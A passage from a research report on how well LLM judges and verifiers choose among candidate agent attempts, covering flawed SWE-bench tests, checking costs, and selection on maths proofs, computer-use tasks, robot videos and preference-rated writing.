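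Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, found even more doubtful patches. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Other model calls then tried to write a test that the developers' fix would pass and Claude's patch would fail. Only 58.2% of Claude's patches passed the original tests and survived this search. That means 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. (The paper gives the figure as 26.8% of passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.)

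A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong, because a bug report may allow several behaviours. Earlier estimates of the error rate were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but passed. The studies used different agents and looked for errors in different ways, so the higher recent figures do not show that patches have become worse.

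A patch can also behave correctly and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which fits the earlier evidence that reviewers often disagree. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

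Some rejected patches had only style problems, while others broke other code or did not fix the issue. Human contributors can normally respond to feedback, but the agents had no chance to, and the maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required code details that the issue did not specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a valid fix without that function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for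 behaviour that the issue did not mention.

The audit covered difficult tasks, so these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken, because their tests are too strict or too weak or their instructions are incomplete or misleading.

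These errors affect every measure of selection in this report that relies on hidden tests. A selector gets credit for choosing a wrong patch that the tests accept and loses credit for choosing a correct one that they reject. A judge that follows the issue more faithfully may therefore score lower than one whose choices happen to match the assumptions built into the tests.

A judge that remembers the developers' fix for a task may also choose a patch simply because it matches. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Agentic Interpretation* avoids this problem by using repositories newer than the models it tests.

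### Knowing what to check

Even more thorough checking still requires knowing what the code should do. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of the required behaviour, and then prove that its code met it. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input the specification allows. Yet Claude solved 83.8% to 85.6% of tasks this way, depending on the proof software, compared with 85.0% without a specification.

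When the researchers supplied a correct specification instead, Claude solved 95.1% on average. Part of the gain came from the hint about which code to change, but the specification added about seven percentage points beyond that. Claude's own specifications usually failed because they covered only some of the behaviour the issue required. A selector that writes its own tests has the same problem, because it can only test requirements it has identified.

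### What does checking cost?

CodeMonkeys spent about $2,292 on model calls for 500 tasks, or $4.58 per task. About 6% of this went to the final judge and 19% to writing the tests, which also helped the agent improve its patches. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

Agent-as-a-Verifier is much slower than the reading judge. It took tens of minutes to check one attempt, while the reading judge made about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds. An agent needed about three minutes to produce an attempt, so an operator with a fixed amount of time could produce many more candidates and choose among them with a faster judge, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

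One way to run fewer tests is to run them only while training the judge. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a critic for the OpenHands agent, trained from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder. During training, the last step of an attempt is worth 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and each earlier step is worth 99% of the next. The trained critic reads an attempt and predicts these values without running the tests. Using the critic to choose among five attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 60.6% to 66.4%. Wang reports no oracle figure, so the recovery is unknown.

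Reading long attempts can also use many tokens. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a selector with three steps. A trained model reads 16 attempts and keeps eight, existing and newly written tests narrow these down, and the trained model's scores determine the final choice. With the DeepSWE-Preview agent, the selector used about 1,035,000 tokens per task, more than the 850,000 the agent needed to write the candidates.

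LatentSift replaces the first reading by recording the model's internal activations while the agent works and comparing them with those from earlier successful and failed attempts. This cut the tokens used for selection by 62%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%. On another agent, R2EGym, LatentSift solved 47.7% of tasks, while the best of the readers that use more compute solved 49.7%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies often do not provide.

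The first filter may not need to be very accurate. When at least one of the 16 DeepSWE candidates was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time and the trained reader 97.4%. A random eight would have included one 93.2% of the time.

In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small trained model scores the agent's next action, and the agent proposes alternatives only if the score is low, which happened on fewer than 4% of steps. This avoids generating several complete candidates. The table compares this approach on SWE-bench Verified with choosing among three finished attempts, which the agent's own model judged using the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method. Costs are multiples of the cost of a single attempt.

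| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Judge chooses among three | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Checks on selected actions | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Oracle chooses among three | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The judge recovered only about 6% of the possible gain with MiniMax and 21% with DeepSeek, so most of the money spent on extra attempts brought no benefit. Checking selected actions did at least as well and cost only about a tenth more than a single attempt. However, its gains of about 1.7 percentage points were not much larger than the variation between runs, and Zou and colleagues left out the cost of the small model's calls. They also tuned the method for MiniMax on 202 of the 500 test tasks, which may have slightly inflated the MiniMax result.

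## How well does judge-based selection work outside code?

A judge helps most when checking an answer takes less work or knowledge than producing it. This is often true of math problems but rarely true of questions that depend on remembering a fact. When an agent operates a computer, how much a judge helps also depends on how much of the agent's work it can see. Open-ended writing has no independent test of correctness, so researchers can only measure how often a judge agrees with a chosen set of ratings.

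### What makes an answer easy to check?

Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks by verifier gain, the increase in accuracy from keeping only the answers that a verifier accepts. They plotted each task's gain without listing the values, but described two clear groups.

| Task | Problems | What a check requires | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | Comparing the grid with the rules | Higher |
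| 3SAT (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | Testing each condition once | Higher |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1,319 | Following or redoing the calculation | Higher |
| AIME (contest maths) | 963 | Following or redoing the argument | Higher |
| Matrix multiplication | 1,000 | Redoing the multiplication | Lower |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 2,442 | Knowing the answer | Lower |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 198 | Knowing the science | Lower |
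| MMLU, science and technology | 316 | Knowing the subject | Lower |
| MMLU, social sciences | 308 | Knowing the subject | Lower |

A 3SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding them can mean trying many combinations, while checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains on 3SAT and Sudoku to this difference in effort, but it can be only part of the explanation because their puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells. In the paper's example of a 3SAT puzzle, setting the variable d to true satisfies all six conditions, so solving it takes hardly more work than checking it.

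Judges have no such shortcut for factual questions. A judge that lacks the date a treaty was signed may rate 1713 and 1731 as equally plausible. It then accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verifier gain is zero. A judge that could look up the date might do much better, but these verifiers could not look anything up.

A judge can also raise its verifier gain by recognising easy problems, so these results do not show how well the judges would choose among several answers to the same problem.

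### Mathematics with a known answer

Landesberg tested that directly on 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong. The table compares the results with those from the main study of chat answers. The description of the maths test does not name the judge.

| Measure | Chat answers | Maths answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-task correlation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
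| Share of variation in quality that is between tasks | 81% | 30% |
| Recovery | 21% | 30% |

The gap between overall and within-task agreement persisted in the maths data but was much smaller. Most of the variation was among answers to the same problem, so recognising easy problems could not raise the overall correlation as much. The judge was only slightly better at ranking answers to the same problem, and it still missed 70% of the possible gain. An objectively correct answer makes a judge easier to evaluate but does not ensure that it chooses well.

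Other judges have achieved large gains on maths contest problems. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, an ordinary pointwise judge raised accuracy on AIME from 71.5% to 83.3%, and the full method, which uses finer scores and a tournament, raised it to 90.0%. On HMMT, another contest, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.5% with the ordinary judge and 73.3% with the full method. The full method removed 65% of the failures on AIME and 44% on HMMT, compared with 12% on SWE-bench Lite, perhaps partly because the maths problems more often had a correct candidate to find.

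Numerical answers are also easy to count, so a judge should have to beat a majority vote. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b both to write and to judge answers to 19 hard contest problems. They report that a knockout tournament followed by repeated scoring of the finalists did substantially better than choosing the most common answer.

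### Choosing among proofs

A proof may have no final answer to compare, and a faulty argument can reach a correct answer. Researchers therefore rely on experts to grade whether the argument is valid, although these grades are less certain than a known answer.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a judge called ProofGrader that scores proofs from 0 to 7 and combines several runs. It chose among 16 proofs for each problem:

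| Selector | Average expert mark of the chosen proof |
|---|---|
| Simple judge that only decides right or wrong | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Oracle | 4.62 |

The paper describes this as closing 78% of the gap, but it measures that gap from the simple judge rather than from random choice, so the 78% is not a recovery figure.

ProofGrader is also given a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a selector would not normally have. Without them, the average error of one judge, o3, rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points, largely because its marks were now 0.92 points too high on average. Raising every proof's mark by the same amount would not change the ranking, which may be why Mahdavi and colleagues, using 29 problems from the same project, found that a reference proof or marking scheme did not improve selection.

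Only 14 of those 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16 that o3 wrote for each. A perfect selector would therefore succeed on 48%, and each problem changes a selector's result by 3.4 percentage points. Mahdavi and colleagues used two judges to compare scoring proofs separately with running pairwise tournaments, on this set and on another with 60 problems. Neither method was consistently better. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), o4-mini judged eight of its own proofs for each of 134 problems, and selecting by tournament improved accuracy by 17%.

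Judges are least reliable when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It judged about 85% of the proofs correctly, but every proof it accepted was wrong. At that error rate, if only one proof in 100 were correct and GPT-5 accepted it, GPT-5 would also accept about 14 wrong ones. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem.

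High accuracy can also come from clues that have little to do with the mathematics. On a test set of 292 proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that accepts a proof only if the problem does not contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a line of three hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used hyphens to separate sections. The word "triangle" cannot help a selector, since all the proofs it compares are for the same problem.

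Training can teach a judge similar habits. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on experts' verdicts. Among the proofs it accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, and the model accepted far fewer of the correct solutions. The researchers suspect it mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications.

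### Choosing among computer-use attempts

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested selection on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or a photo. A script checks whether the agent completed each task.

An attempt can involve dozens of screenshots, most of them irrelevant. A model therefore compares the screen before and after each action and describes what changed. For mouse actions, it also gets a marker where the pointer acted and an enlarged view of that area. The judge gets these descriptions and the first and last screenshots for every attempt, then picks one attempt. GPT-5 was both agent and judge in the results below.

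| Attempts per task | Random choice | Judge | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% | about 79% | about 43% |

The oracle figure for ten attempts can be calculated from other results in the paper. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the judge chose a successful one 78.4% of the time. Those tasks account for about 125 of the judge's 252 successes, so all ten attempts must have succeeded on about 127 or 128 other tasks. An oracle would succeed on both groups, for a total of about 287 tasks.

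The paper also reports that, according to human reviewers, the judge was right on 92.8% of the mixed tasks. But the reviewers re-examined only the choices that the scripts had marked wrong, so their review could only raise the score. It would have been fairer to also check some of the choices marked right.

Of the 12 errors that remained, eight came from false descriptions. In one of these, the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to −17, but the description left out the minus sign. In the other four errors, the agent had changed a file by running code, failed to notice that the change had worked, and then overwritten it using the mouse and keyboard. The judge preferred these attempts to ones that stopped after the code had worked, apparently because their descriptions were more detailed.

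The information given to the judge clearly affects the result. GPT-5 mini succeeded in 49.8% of its attempts on average. When a judge chose among ten attempts using the descriptions, the success rate rose to 60.2%. A judge that saw only a few screenshots from each attempt reached 56.0%, and a method that scored each attempt separately from 1 to 5 reached 50.4%. Comparing the attempts therefore seems to account for much of the gain, although the methods also differed in other ways.

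The judge's ability matters as well. Ten attempts by Qwen3-VL-30B succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. Selecting among them raised the success rate to 40.9% when Qwen described and judged the attempts itself, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both.

The evidence from other agent tasks is less consistent. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested how well judges choose among ten attempts at each of 14 tasks. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. Selection by the best judge, an agent with specially refined judging instructions, raised the success rate to 45.5%, and selection by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a scoring rubric raised it to 38.4%. Selection by GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than a single attempt. The gap between the two best judges is equivalent to one task, which is too small to rank them reliably.

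Running several attempts at a task is also generally less practical in computer use than in code repair, because the effects of unwanted attempts can be hard to discard. Ten attempts to send an email may send ten emails, whereas an operator can make ten copies of a repository and delete nine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that their method needs isolated copies of the computer, and that attempts can still interfere with one another through shared online accounts.

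### Medical records and robot videos

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also tested its method on MedAgentBench, where agents find patient information, look up guidelines and use other tools in a simulated health-record system. Claude Opus 4.8 made five attempts at each task. Selecting among them raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%, a gain similar to those on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. MedAgentBench tasks have checkable outcomes, so the result is weak evidence of whether a judge can choose the best medical advice.

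In the paper's robot test, the judge, Qwen 3.6 35B, watched 500 pairs of videos in which robots followed the same instruction, and decided which robot in each pair had made more progress. This measures something different from selection. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, ordinary scores | 70.8% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained on robot data | 81.4% |
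| Qwen 3.6 35B, finer scores, one evaluation | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, finer scores, eight evaluations | 87.4% |

The ordinary scores may be misleadingly low if ties counted as errors, as they did in the paper's code tests. Repetition added 5.9 percentage points on video, about twice the gain on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that random variation caused a larger share of the errors on video.

A judge that can tell which of two robots made more progress may still be unable to tell whether either finished the task. The paper's Terminal-Bench data show a similar problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored attempts step by step, the scores tended to rise even in attempts that failed. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.77 for failed attempts and 0.85 for successful ones.

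### Answers with no independent test

For an essay or a piece of advice, the "oracle" is usually the answer that people liked best. Recovery then measures how well the judge predicts those people's preferences, which another group of readers might not share.

Landesberg's smaller tests include one dataset of this kind, HelpSteer2, in which people rated two answers to each prompt. On 300 prompts, the judge recovered 49.5% of the possible gain. If the two answers' ratings always differed by the same amount, this would mean the judge chose the higher-rated answer about 75% of the time.

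On RewardBench 2, which labels answers as acceptable or unacceptable, recovery was 86.7% with four answers per prompt. The within-task correlation was almost the same on both datasets (0.62 and 0.63), so it could not have been used to predict this difference. Because the datasets differ in their prompts, labels and number of candidates, the comparison does not show that acceptable answers are generally easier to recognise than preferred ones.

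Operators who want to please particular readers can use a judge to select writing, and can test the judge against those readers' choices. But people may prefer a confident answer that is wrong, and a judge that predicts their choices perfectly would select it too.
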